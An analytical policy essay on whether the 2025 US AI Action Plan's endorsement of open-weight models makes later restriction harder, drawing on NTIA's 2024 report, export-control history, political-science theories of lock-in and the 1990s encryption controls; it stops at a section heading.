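# Does official endorsement of open-weight AI models make them harder to restrict later?

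## What the US government endorsed in 2025

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model stays on its provider's servers, and people use it through a website or programming interface. The Trump administration endorsed open-weight models in *America's AI Action Plan*, a White House strategy document released on 23 July 2025. In a section titled "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI", the administration wrote that the country needs "leading open models founded on American values". Endorsement here means an official statement that a technology serves the national interest or national values, whether or not money or law backs it.

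One claim about such an endorsement is that it will make open models harder to restrict, because officials would have to contradict their own words, and the firms and researchers who had come to depend on the models would fight to keep them. The opposing claim is that official enthusiasm commits governments to little, and that they drop it quickly once something goes visibly wrong. Restriction here means any official limit on releasing or using a model, from testing before release to an outright ban. The disagreement matters if open models ever become dangerous, for example by giving unskilled attackers real help with hacking or biological weapons. Under either claim, the timing of a restriction also matters, because even a government that reverses its policy cannot recall weights that are already in other hands.

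### Open and closed models

WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), a law firm's note on the first American attempt to control exports of weights, describes weights as numerical parameters that help determine a model's output for a given input. A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic, in which the weights are the multipliers, to produce a probability for each possible next piece of text. Training sets the weights. The model guesses the next piece of a real document, and the training program measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, repeating this over an enormous body of text. Most of the expense is in the data and computing power for training, which someone who obtains the finished weights does not have to pay for.

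The provider of a closed model keeps the weights and sees every request, so it can refuse requests, close an abuser's account, or change the model for all users at once. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights and gives up those powers. People often call such models "open source", a term the OECD (2025) considers a misleading legacy from software. Openness comes in degrees. A developer may publish the weights but keep the training data and code private, and the more it publishes, the more easily others can reproduce, modify and use the model.

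A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after publishing it, because the copies are ordinary files on other people's machines. Llama 3 8B, which the American company Meta released in 2024, has eight billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 16 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. If Meta deleted the original and published a safer version, every existing copy would still work as before. Owners of a copy can also train it further (fine-tuning) to remove the refusals the developer built in. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, traces the main risks of open models to this loss of control over who has a model and how they alter it. A late restriction could still do some good, since websites that host models could take one down and make it harder for newcomers to find. But it would not affect people who had already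 saved a copy, and they are likely to include anyone who badly wanted one.

### The open-model section of the Action Plan

AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, has the full text of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan's section on open models has one paragraph of argument and five recommended actions.

The argument begins with practical benefits that were not controversial in 2025. Startups can adapt open models without depending on a closed provider. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter of July 2026, later repeated this point on behalf of business customers generally. Companies and governments with sensitive data can run an open model on their own machines instead of sending the data to a vendor. Academic researchers need the weights, and often the training data, to run rigorous experiments.

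The open-model section doesn't define American values, so the best guide is the section just before it, on free speech and American values in frontier AI (the most capable models of the day). There, the administration asks that the AI the government buys reflect truth "rather than social engineering agendas". It recommends that agencies buy only from developers whose language models are free of "top-down ideological bias", and that federal testers examine Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship. So a model founded on American values seems to be one without an imposed political slant, especially the Chinese government's.

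Describing an open model by its national values is a little odd, because anyone who downloads the model can train out the values its developer trained in. The description therefore holds mainly for people who use the model unmodified, who are probably the majority. It may matter more for the later politics of open models than as a description of them. An official who supports open models because their benefits exceed their risks has a reason to withdraw that support if the balance changes. Support based on national values has no such condition, so new evidence about hacking or biology would not obviously count against it.

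The plan's geostrategic claim is more careful than the press coverage suggested. According to the plan, open models "could become global standards in some areas of business and in academic research" and therefore have geostrategic value. The words "could" and "some areas" limit the claim. The administration did not explain the mechanism, but it is familiar from other technologies. Once enough companies and laboratories have built tools, products and staff skills around one family of models, switching is expensive, and the country that makes those models gains influence. The value depends on people choosing American models, which is why the plan's sentence about values also includes the word "leading".

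According to the next sentence, whether and how to release a model, open or closed, is "fundamentally up to the developer", and the government's part is to "create a supportive environment for open models". OpenAI, which kept its strongest models closed, could take this as an assurance that Washington would not force it to publish them, and Meta could take it as an assurance that Washington would not stop it from publishing its own. The assurance to Meta bears directly on restriction, because requiring a licence or a government test before release would move part of the decision from the developer to the state.

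The five recommended actions are these:

1. Improve the financial market for computing power, so that startups and academics can buy it through spot and forward contracts, as traders buy commodities, instead of signing long contracts with the largest cloud companies.
2. Work with technology companies to give researchers more access to private computing power, models, data and software through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot programme of the National Science Foundation.
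3. Build a lean, lasting organisation to run NAIRR, so that it can serve more researchers and teachers.
4. Publish a new national strategic plan for AI research and development, to guide federal spending on research.
5. Have the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, bring interested parties together to promote open models among small and medium-sized businesses.

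Only the last of these actions mentions open models. Cheaper computing power would help a startup planning to keep its weights secret just as much as one planning to publish them. None of the actions comes with a sum of money or a deadline.

### What the text binds and what it leaves out

The Action Plan is executive policy. Congress did not vote on it, and it gives no company a legal right to publish weights. Its introduction (copy on Chiang's personal website) describes the objective as "to articulate policy recommendations" that the administration can deliver. Three officials signed it: Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology assistant; David Sacks, the special advisor on AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, who held the national security post. The plan originated in *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive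 order the president issued on presidential authority alone. Any president can quickly withdraw such a document.

Some recommendations gained legal force at once. According to CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, President Trump signed an order the same day, putting the rule about ideological bias in government purchasing into effect. The open-model recommendations got no order of their own.

The most important omission from the open-model section is a capability threshold, meaning a level of dangerous ability, in hacking or biology for example, at which the government's support would end or come up for review. The administration knew about the dangers. Elsewhere in the plan it wrote that AI would grow more useful for cyber offence as well as defence, and the web summary of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* lists separate sections on evaluating national security risks in frontier models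 and on biosecurity. But the open-model section has no link to either. If government testers found that a model about to go online could help someone build a weapon, that section gives them no guidance on what should happen next.

### The 2024 advice to monitor

A year earlier, the government had published its position on whether to restrict open weights. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 asked the Commerce Department to study the issue, which led to NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, published on 30 July 2024. Dual-use foundation models are large general-purpose models that could do serious harm as well as good. According to NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, officials considered restricting the weights, promoting openness, or continuously evaluating the field while building the capacity to respond, and they chose continuous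 evaluation.

Officials based their reasoning on marginal risk, the extra danger that open weights create beyond that from closed models and other sources. In NTIA's *Recommendations* chapter, they found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restriction at that time, but also too little to conclude that restriction would never be justified. A ban would also have cut off research that might settle the question.

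Under the proposed scheme, the government would track one or more leading indicators for each risk, set a threshold for each indicator, and decide on possible responses in advance. It would consider acting when an indicator crossed its threshold and the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. The possible responses ranged from licensing before release, to letting the public use a model only on the developer's servers, to stopping public distribution altogether. Officials could also require hosting platforms to keep restricted weights off their sites.

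NTIA wrote that harms from open models are "difficult to undo once the weights are released", and that restrictions work best before a capability first appears in an open model. It therefore asked the government to measure the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. If closed models gain a dangerous skill nine months ahead of open ones, officials have about nine months to decide. Because closed models provide this early warning, NTIA wanted independent or government audits of some closed models, and tests of certain open models before release.

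Setting thresholds would not have been easy, because size is a poor guide to ability. Llama 3 8B, with eight billion weights, beat the older Llama 2 70B, with seventy billion, on a number of benchmarks, but only the older model was large enough to meet the executive order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. Officials also expected legal trouble, since courts might treat some weights as speech under the First Amendment. They admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively, so the advice to monitor amounted in practice to leaving open models alone.

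### The Diffusion Rule's exemption for published weights

In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department went further towards control but left open models out. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Export controls require a licence before an item or technology goes to foreign countries or foreign persons. The rule covered advanced chips and, for the first time, model weights. An exporter would need a licence to send abroad the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and officials would presume denial for most destinations outside a group of close allies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign policy think tank, pointed out that no existing model met this description.

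The AI Diffusion Rule exempted published model weights, however powerful the model. The outgoing administration promised in a White House fact sheet, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that the rule would not "in any way inhibit the publication" of open weights. The rule's security guidelines for data centres, in the copy at AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), also end with a clause protecting "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code".

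Lawyers who explained the exemption in January 2025 gave two reasons for it. The first is a general principle of American export law. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the export regulations do not cover software and technology that someone has already published. The second is Commerce's own policy judgement, which Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Expanding Controls on Export, Reexport and Transfer* (2025) describes as the government's "present assessment of the balance of risks and benefits". That wording leaves room for a different assessment later. Officials also knew the dangers when they made this choice, since they warned in the rule's preamble that advanced models could lower the barriers to chemical and biological weapons for people without expert training.

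The rule also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most heavily trained open-weight model, presumably because nobody needs to steal a weaker model when a stronger one is free. Each record-setting open release would therefore have freed some closed models from control, so open developers would in effect have set the threshold for everyone. ITIF (2025), a Washington technology policy think tank, criticized the rule for controlling only closed models, calling this a "glaring and counterproductive imbalance".

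None of this took full effect. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but by then Commerce had announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement (WilmerHale, *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused*, 2025). The Trump administration had also rescinded Executive Order 14110. It had dropped two of the Biden administration's main AI policies within four months of taking office, which is some evidence that an executive policy on AI does little by itself to bind the next government.

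### How much was new

Very little changed in law, and anyone could publish weights without a federal licence both before and after 23 July 2025. Official support was not new either, as NTIA had recommended in 2024 that the government encourage openness, perhaps through subsidies, and had singled out NAIRR as a promising way to do it. The patriotic themes had a precedent too. In *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance to America’s Economy* (2024), New America's Open Technology Institute welcomed NTIA's finding that open models could serve American geopolitical interests. NTIA also wanted the United States to work with allies so that uses of open models would support democracy and freedom over autocracy.

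The only new policies were the plan for a market in computing power and the instruction to NTIA to promote open models among smaller businesses. The language changed more than the policy. The case for open models had appeared in 2024 in an agency report, alongside their drawbacks and conditions, but in 2025 the president's own programme for winning a race against China presented it as a matter of national values.

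The provisions the administration dropped probably matter more than those it added. The Action Plan kept NTIA's 2024 support for open models, but its open-model section has no counterpart to NTIA's indicators and thresholds, or to NTIA's statement that the option to restrict remained open. The rescinded executive order had also provided for the government to collect certain test results from the developers of powerful models, which NTIA had counted as a step towards better evidence.

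The White House's unconditional endorsement of open-weight models in July 2025 made later restrictions harder to justify, though it did not make them illegal. Nor would a restriction have broken a promise about thresholds, since the administration had never named one. Under NTIA's scheme, an official who wanted to stop a release could have shown that the model crossed a published threshold. After July 2025, that official would have to argue from scratch that something the White House had praised without conditions had become too dangerous to allow.

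### How supporters and critics read it

Most early readers took the section as a clear win for open models. FedScoop (2025), a news site that covers federal technology, reported "a strong endorsement", and CSET's summary described the administration as strongly backing open models. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, was more reserved. Its *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source* called the plan a blueprint and identified recommendations to watch as agencies began to carry them out. This was the better reading because the five actions contain so little.

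The most detailed support came from people who work on open models. The Interconnects newsletter post *The White House's Plan for Open Models* called the opening argument "quite sensible" and added that startups building on open models were by then mostly using Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, though larger firms were warier of Chinese models. This explains much of the geostrategic language, since the open models most likely to become a standard in the summer of 2025 were not American.

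The argument against endorsing open models is that anyone can use them, which is also their appeal. CSET's analysts warn that adversaries and criminals can use an open model without the resources to build one, and that open American models may help rivals keep pace in some areas of AI research. They list scams, disinformation, fake intimate images and support for hacking among the likely misuses. The plan is open to this objection because its third part, on diplomacy and security, calls for preventing adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment", while its open-model section recommends support for models it describes as available for anyone in the world to download.

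Supporters can reply that a Chinese laboratory with good open models of its own gains little from an American one. That is plausible as long as the two countries' open models are about equally capable. The argument is much weaker if an American company publishes a model well ahead of anything available in China, and it does not apply to a criminal group that could never have trained its own model.

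## How an endorsement could bind later governments, and how an incident could free them

The open-model section of the Action Plan gave nobody a legal right and came with no budget, so a later government could drop it in a day. If it binds that government at all, it will be because of what others have done in the meantime. Companies may have built products on open models, agencies may have adopted them, and officials will have praised them in public. Political scientists have studied such effects for decades, mostly in welfare policy and diplomacy. The argument that endorsement leads to lock-in applies their work to a technology they were not writing about. Lock-in means that a policy becomes harder to change over time because people, firms and institutions have come to depend on it.

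### How a policy creates its own defenders

Policies can create the interest groups that later defend them, a process political scientists call policy feedback. *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson, 1993) reviewed research in which policies often came before the groups that supported them. After Congress first made Civil War pensions more generous, veterans organised to demand better ones. In the 1930s, New Deal farm programmes brought southern cotton producers together with the richer corn and wheat farmers of the Midwest. Their organisation, the American Farm Bureau Federation, became very influential in Congress and often helped conservatives there to oppose the plans of urban liberals.

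A policy can give people both a reason and the means to organise. In some countries, including Sweden, the government let trade unions run the unemployment insurance funds. This gave workers a practical reason to join, and membership rose quickly and stayed higher than elsewhere.

Open-weight models could produce both effects. A startup whose product runs on a free model has a reason to fight a rule that would cut off the next version, since it would then have to pay a closed provider or fall behind. A federal agency that runs an open model on its own servers to keep sensitive data in-house has a similar interest and can argue for it from inside the government. The means to resist a restriction are more modest. The Action Plan told NTIA to bring interested parties together to promote open models among smaller businesses. Anyone who attends those meetings will know other users and the responsible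 officials before any restriction is proposed.

Even something this small could matter, because Pierson expects feedback to be strongest where interest groups are not yet well established. In the early 1960s, when the American women's movement had few organisations, the federal government helped set up a network of state commissions. The initiative was weak by most standards, but it paid for people in the movement to communicate and influenced which groups formed. The politics of open weights was just as unsettled in 2025.

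One problem with this part of the argument is that a policy can also organise its opponents. In the early 1970s, Congress passed regulations that applied to nearly every industry, and companies that had little else in common formed or revived joint lobbies such as the Business Roundtable. An endorsement of open-weight models could similarly organise closed developers who compete with them, or biosecurity experts who fear them.

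The other problem seems more serious for measuring the endorsement's effect. Veterans got their pensions from the government, but startups got their open models from Meta and Alibaba, which were publishing them well before July 2025. The startups would have had something to defend even if the White House had said nothing, so a strong lobby for open models would not by itself show that the endorsement created it. Pierson warns of this kind of looseness in the research generally, where persuasive examples are easy to find but nobody knows how common the effect is.

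### Why the cost of changing course rises

The endorsement could still matter as an early signal. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) explains why early events can have large effects, starting with a game of chance. A player draws a ball at random from a large urn containing one red ball and one black ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full.

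The chance of red on the first draw is 1/2. If red comes up, the urn holds two red balls and one black, so the chance of red on the next draw is 2/3, and after another red it is 3/4. The chance of three reds in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or 1/4, twice the chance of three heads from a fair coin. After some hundreds of draws, the proportion of red barely moves, because one more ball makes little difference. Red has no advantage over black, and the proportion could have settled almost anywhere, depending on the early draws.

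Economists call this pattern increasing returns, meaning each step along a path makes the next step along it more likely. Pierson draws on the economist Brian Arthur's four conditions for increasing returns in technology, and all four plausibly apply to open models.

1. **Set-up costs.** A company that has bought machines to run a model, and trained the model further on its own data, spreads that cost over every additional use.
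2. **Learning.** Its engineers get better at working with that model, which is a reason to stay with its successors.
3. **Coordination.** Programmers write tools for the models that many people already use, and the tools attract more users.
4. **Expectations.** Nobody wants to build on something that may disappear, so people choose what they think others will choose.

An official statement can have an effect without any money behind it by changing what companies expect. A company choosing between an open and a closed model in late 2025 had to guess whether open models would still be legal and plentiful in five years. The White House had just made open models a national priority, which was useful evidence that they would be. If enough companies reasoned this way, their investments would have helped keep open models legal and plentiful.

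Pierson argues that reversing course is harder in politics than in business. A politician bears the drawbacks of a change now, while the benefits come later and may go to someone else. David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, declined to tackle the long-term finances of Social Security, the public pension system, because he didn't want to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010. Similarly, an official who restricts a powerful open model faces immediate complaints from startups, while the attack it prevents might have happened under another president, and nobody can prove that it would have happened at all.

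Pensions also show how far lock-in can go. In Social Security, today's workers pay for today's retirees, so a move to private savings accounts in the 1980s would have made one generation pay for its parents' retirement as well as its own. According to Pierson, this made any major privatisation unthinkable for Reagan. Margaret Thatcher was able to shift much of retirement provision to the private sector in Britain, where successive governments had kept changing the earnings-related pension and it had never matured. The two leaders had similar aims, and much of the difference in what they achieved came from how many people already depended on the public scheme.

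Open models differ from pensions in that their release is irrevocable. A company that has downloaded a model keeps it whatever the government does about later ones, while a retiree whose pension stops loses an income. A restriction on new models therefore deprives existing users only of future versions and perhaps some technical support, which should soften their opposition. Some opposition will remain, because models go out of date within months and much of the value of relying on open models is in the expected supply of better ones.

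Lock-in can also happen without lobbying, because past policy affects what a government can do. During the 1970s energy crisis, American officials looked for ways to intervene in energy production and found that the government had little of the necessary expertise, partly because earlier policies had never required it. Similarly, a government that promotes open models for several years without testing many of them could have few people able to tell which ones are dangerous if it later wants to restrict them.

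### Holding officials to their own words

Public statements can also constrain the people who make them. The European Union's eastward expansion is the standard example. During the Cold War, western European leaders often said that their community was meant for all the peoples of Europe. They did not have to act on this while the eastern countries were under communist rule. After 1989 those countries asked to join, and several members were unenthusiastic because they expected to lose subsidies or face cheaper competitors.

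The members who favoured expansion had too little bargaining power to force the others to accept it, so they and the applicants quoted the old promises. A government that openly refused would have had to explain why it had never meant what it said for thirty years. Open opposition faded, though the opponents' interests had not changed. Membership negotiations with the first group of former communist countries began in 1998. Political scientists call this rhetorical entrapment.

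If officials proposed a compulsory licence for releasing open-weight models, a company could quote the Action Plan's sentence about American values and call the licence un-American. Officials who privately thought the licence necessary might decide to avoid the argument.

This may not work as well in Washington. European governments negotiate with the same partners year after year, so a reputation for breaking promises hurts them. An American administration lasts four or eight years, and a president from the other party loses nothing by contradicting a predecessor and may even want to. Entrapment should therefore be strongest within the administration that made the endorsement and weak after a change of party.

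Entrapment also requires a reasonably clear promise, because a vague one is easy to reinterpret. The Action Plan did not define American values, and its language favours American models more than openness. An official who restricted Chinese open models would be following the text. An official who restricted an American model could say that the endorsement had never meant giving adversaries a weapon, and could cite the plan's criticism of free-riding. The wording would be most awkward for an administration that restricted an American company's open model while equally capable Chinese models stayed online, since foreign models would probably benefit.

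Voters are the other possible source of pressure. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled an international crisis in which each leader can attack, escalate or back down. A leader who backs down suffers a political penalty at home, known as audience costs, which grows as the public confrontation continues. In the model, the side with the stronger domestic audience, such as a democracy, is always less likely to back down. By analogy, a president who had praised open models for years would face a larger penalty for restricting them than one who had mentioned them once.

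The evidence for audience costs is thin even in the field where the idea originated. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) examined crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Two of its explanations also apply to technology policy. Leaders rarely commit themselves without leaving a way out, and the Action Plan's hedged wording leaves plenty of room to change course. The public also cares more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches the leader's earlier statements.

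Leaders also lose less support for reversing course when they can justify it. *Is There a Trump Effect?* (Evers, Fisher and Schaaf, 2019) reports a survey experiment, run during the 2016 presidential transition, about a leader who makes an international threat and then backs down. The leader was described as Donald Trump, Barack Obama or simply "The President". Republicans and Democrats punished Trump equally for backing down. But Trump and Obama both lost less support when they justified the retreat as being in America's interest, and even Democrats accepted this from Trump. An official restricting a dangerous open model could offer the same justification.

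The Action Plan resembles a promise to stay out more than a threat, since it left decisions about release to developers. Researchers have asked people about a president who promises to stay out of a foreign conflict and then enters it. In one experiment, the president lost support, though less than for abandoning a threat. A later replication, *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?*, found no loss of support.

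These studies are about war, and they provide little evidence about a technical subject that most voters don't follow. The people likely to punish an official for restricting open weights are the developers, startups and investors who depend on them. Audience costs therefore probably add little to policy feedback here, because the people who would remember the endorsement are mostly those who already had money at stake.

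### Learning about the danger too late

The last part of the lock-in argument is about timing. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, a government can easily change how it develops but cannot tell what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

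In *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue that officials may discover that an open-weight model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after people have downloaded and misused it, because nobody systematically tests these models in advance. Their concern is that the weights themselves come with "no undo button". They do not argue that official endorsement makes policy harder to change.

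The dilemma is therefore worse for open weights than for most technologies, because the copies would remain even if the political obstacles to restricting them disappeared. If endorsements do not bind later governments, it is still unclear whether those governments could act early enough.

Closed models give policymakers a warning, NTIA's policymaking runway, that varies a good deal in length. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models trailed the best closed ones by roughly 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The gap can be much smaller. In 2025 Anthropic said that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. By July an updated version of R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was ahead of Opus 4 on combined scores for general ability. These scores don't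 measure weapons knowledge, so they don't prove that R1 was equally dangerous, but there is little reason to count on a long warning.

### How an incident could reverse the policy

An endorsement could be reversed quickly if it has lasted mainly because senior officials weren't looking at it. They can deal with only a few problems at a time, so many policies survive this way. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones found that policies tend to change little for long periods and then change abruptly, a pattern they call punctuated equilibrium.

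During a quiet period, a small circle of officials, companies and experts runs the policy, and its members share a favourable view of the technology. When the technology's public image worsens, politicians outside the circle see something to gain, and they open hearings or propose rules in committees and agencies that the circle doesn't control. The publicity attracts more politicians, who open more hearings. Increasing returns, which had supported the policy, now work against it, and an industry that looked secure because nobody was challenging it can quickly lose its protection.

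A focusing event, a sudden, visible harm that moves an issue up the political agenda, often turns the picture bad. Thomas Birkland, the political scientist most associated with the idea, emphasizes surprise because the public hears about the event at about the same time as officials do, so nobody in government has had time to prepare a reassuring account. People who already wanted a change then have an opportunity, and it helps if they have a proposal ready.

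The American economic historian Robert Higgs argued that wars and depressions enlarge the federal government, and that it shrinks again after the crisis, but not to its old size. By then, new offices have staff and budgets, and the public is used to them. Policy feedback can therefore protect a restriction as well as an endorsement. If Congress created a licensing office for AI models after an attack, its employees would have an interest in keeping it, and so would developers of closed models if it held back their free competitors.

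These are general theories, and few authors apply them to open weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel do so most clearly in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an opinion article in the AI publication Transformer. They warn that a major incident could quickly turn public opinion and that "one misuse could end openness altogether". They want to preserve open models through safety standards that become stricter as models become more capable. They give no historical case of this happening, so the prediction is plausible but untested.

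Pierson also accepts that governments sometimes jump from one path to another. The British government moved the country to the metric system by making everyone change at once, which no single company could have done. But that switch was fairly cheap when everyone made it together, and Pierson doubts governments will often be willing or able to force an expensive one.

How far an endorsement binds later governments depends a good deal on what they want to restrict. A rule covering only the two or three most capable new models would barely affect most startups, since they could keep using all other open models. Such a rule could pass quickly after an incident, and perhaps without one. A ban on publishing any weights would hit nearly everyone who had invested in open models, so the lock-in argument is much stronger there. People who disagree about whether open models are politically locked in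 may have different restrictions in mind.

The reversal argument also has a weakness, because someone has to connect the incident to an open model. The developer of a downloaded model has no record of an attacker's requests, so investigators may never learn which model was used, or whether one was used at all. Gradual harms are also poor focusing events. A steady rise in automated fraud could do far more damage than one spectacular attack, but no single event would draw attention to it. And if the model turned out to be Chinese, the public might demand restrictions on China rather than on American open models.

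### A worked example

A little arithmetic shows how the two arguments combine. Suppose that open models with some dangerous ability appear at a rate of *r* a month. After the first one, the government takes *a* months to detect the problem and *b* more months to write a rule and bring it into force. The rule stops new releases but cannot affect models that are already out. When it takes effect, the number of dangerous models beyond recall is

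*r*(*a* + *b*).

To illustrate with invented numbers, if two open-weight models are released each month, and the government takes four months to notice and another eight to make a rule, then 2 × (4 + 8) = 24 models will already be out and can't be recalled.

An endorsement could lengthen *b* in several ways. The Action Plan set no threshold, so officials would first have to agree on how dangerous a model must be before they restrict it. They would then need approval from a White House that had published the opposite view. Companies that had invested in open models would lobby Congress and probably sue, and the responsible agency might have more people promoting open models than testing them. If these delays added six months, *b* would be 14 and the total would be 36. A successful endorsement would also raise *r*, because its purpose is to get more American open models published. If *r* rose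 to three a month, the total would be 54.

An incident has the opposite effect on *b*. If nobody acts until an attack occurs a year after the first release, and a frightened government then makes an emergency rule in one month, the total is 2 × (12 + 1) = 26. That is slightly more than under the slower process, even though the government acted eight times as fast, because it learned of the problem only through the attack.

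| Invented scenario (*r* = 2) | Months to detect (*a*) | Months to make a rule (*b*) | Models beyond recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule-making | 4 | 8 | 24 |
| Endorsement slows the rule | 4 | 14 | 36 |
| Emergency rule after an attack | 12 | 1 | 26 |
| Threshold and response agreed in advance | 4 | 2 | 12 |

The approach in the last row is roughly what NTIA recommended in 2024. It does better than the emergency rule even though its *b* is longer, and it doesn't require anyone to be harmed first.

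Delay matters even more when closed models give a warning. If a closed model shows the dangerous ability *L* months before any open one, and the government starts work then, the number of models beyond recall falls to *r*(*a* + *b* − *L*), or to zero if the lead is longer than the whole process. With an invented lead of nine months, the number falls from 24 to 6 under ordinary rule-making, and from 36 to 18 under the process slowed by endorsement. The same six-month delay that raised the total by half now triples it, because the lead covers most of the ordinary process but none of the extra time. With a threshold agreed in advance, the total is zero. Under the emergency rule it is still 26, because the government waits for an attack with an open model instead of acting on the warning.

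The formula is crude because it counts every model equally, although an attacker needs only one. If the next twenty dangerous models are no more useful for an attack than the first, a rule that arrives after the first one does little, so a restriction has to be ready beforehand to be effective. If later models are much more dangerous than the first, as they may well be when abilities are improving quickly, even a late rule prevents a lot of harm. The formula also assumes that everyone obeys the rule. An American rule would not stop a Chinese company from publishing, so *r*(*a* + *b*) is the minimum number of models beyond recall, and the real number could keep growing.

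### Five questions for each case

If the lock-in argument is right, governments will be slow to restrict technologies they have endorsed, even when the danger is known. If the reversal argument is right, they will restrict them quickly after a visible harm, whatever officials said earlier. Five questions help show which argument fits a historical case.

1. **What did the government endorse?** It may have supported a technology, a national industry or the principle of openness, and it may have backed its words with money or law. Support for an industry gives less protection to foreign products, and mere words are easier to withdraw.
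2. **Who gained a stake?** The lock-in argument needs people who invested because of the endorsement and later fought restriction. If they would have invested anyway, the technology created the resistance and the endorsement deserves little of the credit.
3. **What went wrong?** A policy that survived a disaster is good evidence of lock-in. One that survived because there was no disaster is weak evidence for either side.
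4. **How long did restriction take?** There are two clocks, one starting when experts first had evidence of the danger and the other when the public saw harm. A government can be slow by the first and fast by the second.
5. **What was already beyond recall?** A government may reverse its policy within weeks and still be too late, if the thing it wants to control is in other people's hands by then.

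## Encryption software: restrictions that did not return

The American government restricted encryption first and endorsed it afterwards, the reverse of the order for open-weight models. For most of the 1990s, officials treated strong encryption as a weapon and tried to keep foreigners from getting it. They lifted most of those controls in 1999 and 2000. Police and intelligence agencies have asked for new limits several times since then, including after two terrorist attacks, but Congress has not passed any. This is some evidence that governments do not quickly drop their positions on a technology when something goes wrong.

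### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a number, and the simplest attack is to try every possible key, so the strength of the encryption depends heavily on the key's length. Each extra bit (binary digit) doubles the number of keys to try. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many.

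Until 1996, encryption software was on the United States Munitions List, along with tanks and missiles. Exporters needed a licence from the State Department, which consulted the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes. From 1992, companies could get approval fairly easily for mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits, but rarely for anything stronger. Americans could use encryption of any strength within the country, so Netscape shipped one browser with 128-bit keys for Americans and another with 40-bit keys for everyone else. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke one of the 40-bit keys in eight days on borrowed computing time.

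Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote a free program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which let ordinary people encrypt their email. In 1991 the Senate was considering a crime bill with a clause urging communications companies to ensure the government could read customers' messages when the law allowed it. Zimmermann hurried to finish PGP before such a measure could pass, and released it that June. A friend posted it on the internet, and people abroad soon had copies.

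Customs investigators opened a criminal inquiry in 1993 on the theory that putting PGP on the internet amounted to exporting a munition without a licence. Prosecutors closed the inquiry in January 1996 without bringing charges or explaining why. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book, which anyone could legally mail abroad, scan and turn back into a working program.

PGP was released even though the rule against it was already in force. The government did not need time to detect a problem or write a rule, but one upload was still enough to make the release irrevocable. An early restriction on open-weight models could fail in the same way if a single person with access to the weights ignored it.

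### The Clipper chip and key recovery

In April 1993 the Clinton administration tried to give the public strong encryption while still letting police listen to encrypted calls. NSA engineers had designed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with an 80-bit key, and buying a phone with the chip would be voluntary. Under an arrangement known as key escrow, two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and police with legal authority could collect both halves to decrypt the calls.

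Technologists, civil liberties advocates and business leaders all opposed the Clipper chip, according to Discourse Magazine. Foreign customers had no reason to want a phone that the US government could tap. Each chip sent a short block of data with the call, from which police could recover the key, and the receiving chip worked only if the block passed a 16-bit check. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could get strong encryption without police access by trying random blocks until a fake one passed. With 65,536 possible check values, this took less than an hour on average. Few people outside the government bought Clipper phones, and the administration let the project lapse.

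President Clinton moved non-military encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's export controls in November 1996. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", a version of escrow in which a company or another third party could hold the keys. Source code on the internet still needed a licence, although export law generally exempts published software. Customers didn't want key recovery any more than they had wanted Clipper. The 56-bit limit soon looked weak too, and in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

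The FBI also wanted to control encryption inside the United States. In September 1997 the House Intelligence Committee approved a bill that would have required police access to encryption products sold domestically. The House Commerce Committee rejected a similar amendment later that month. The outcome of the 1990s was not inevitable, since some members of Congress were ready to impose a much stricter rule than the existing one.

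### Bernstein, Junger and the end of the controls

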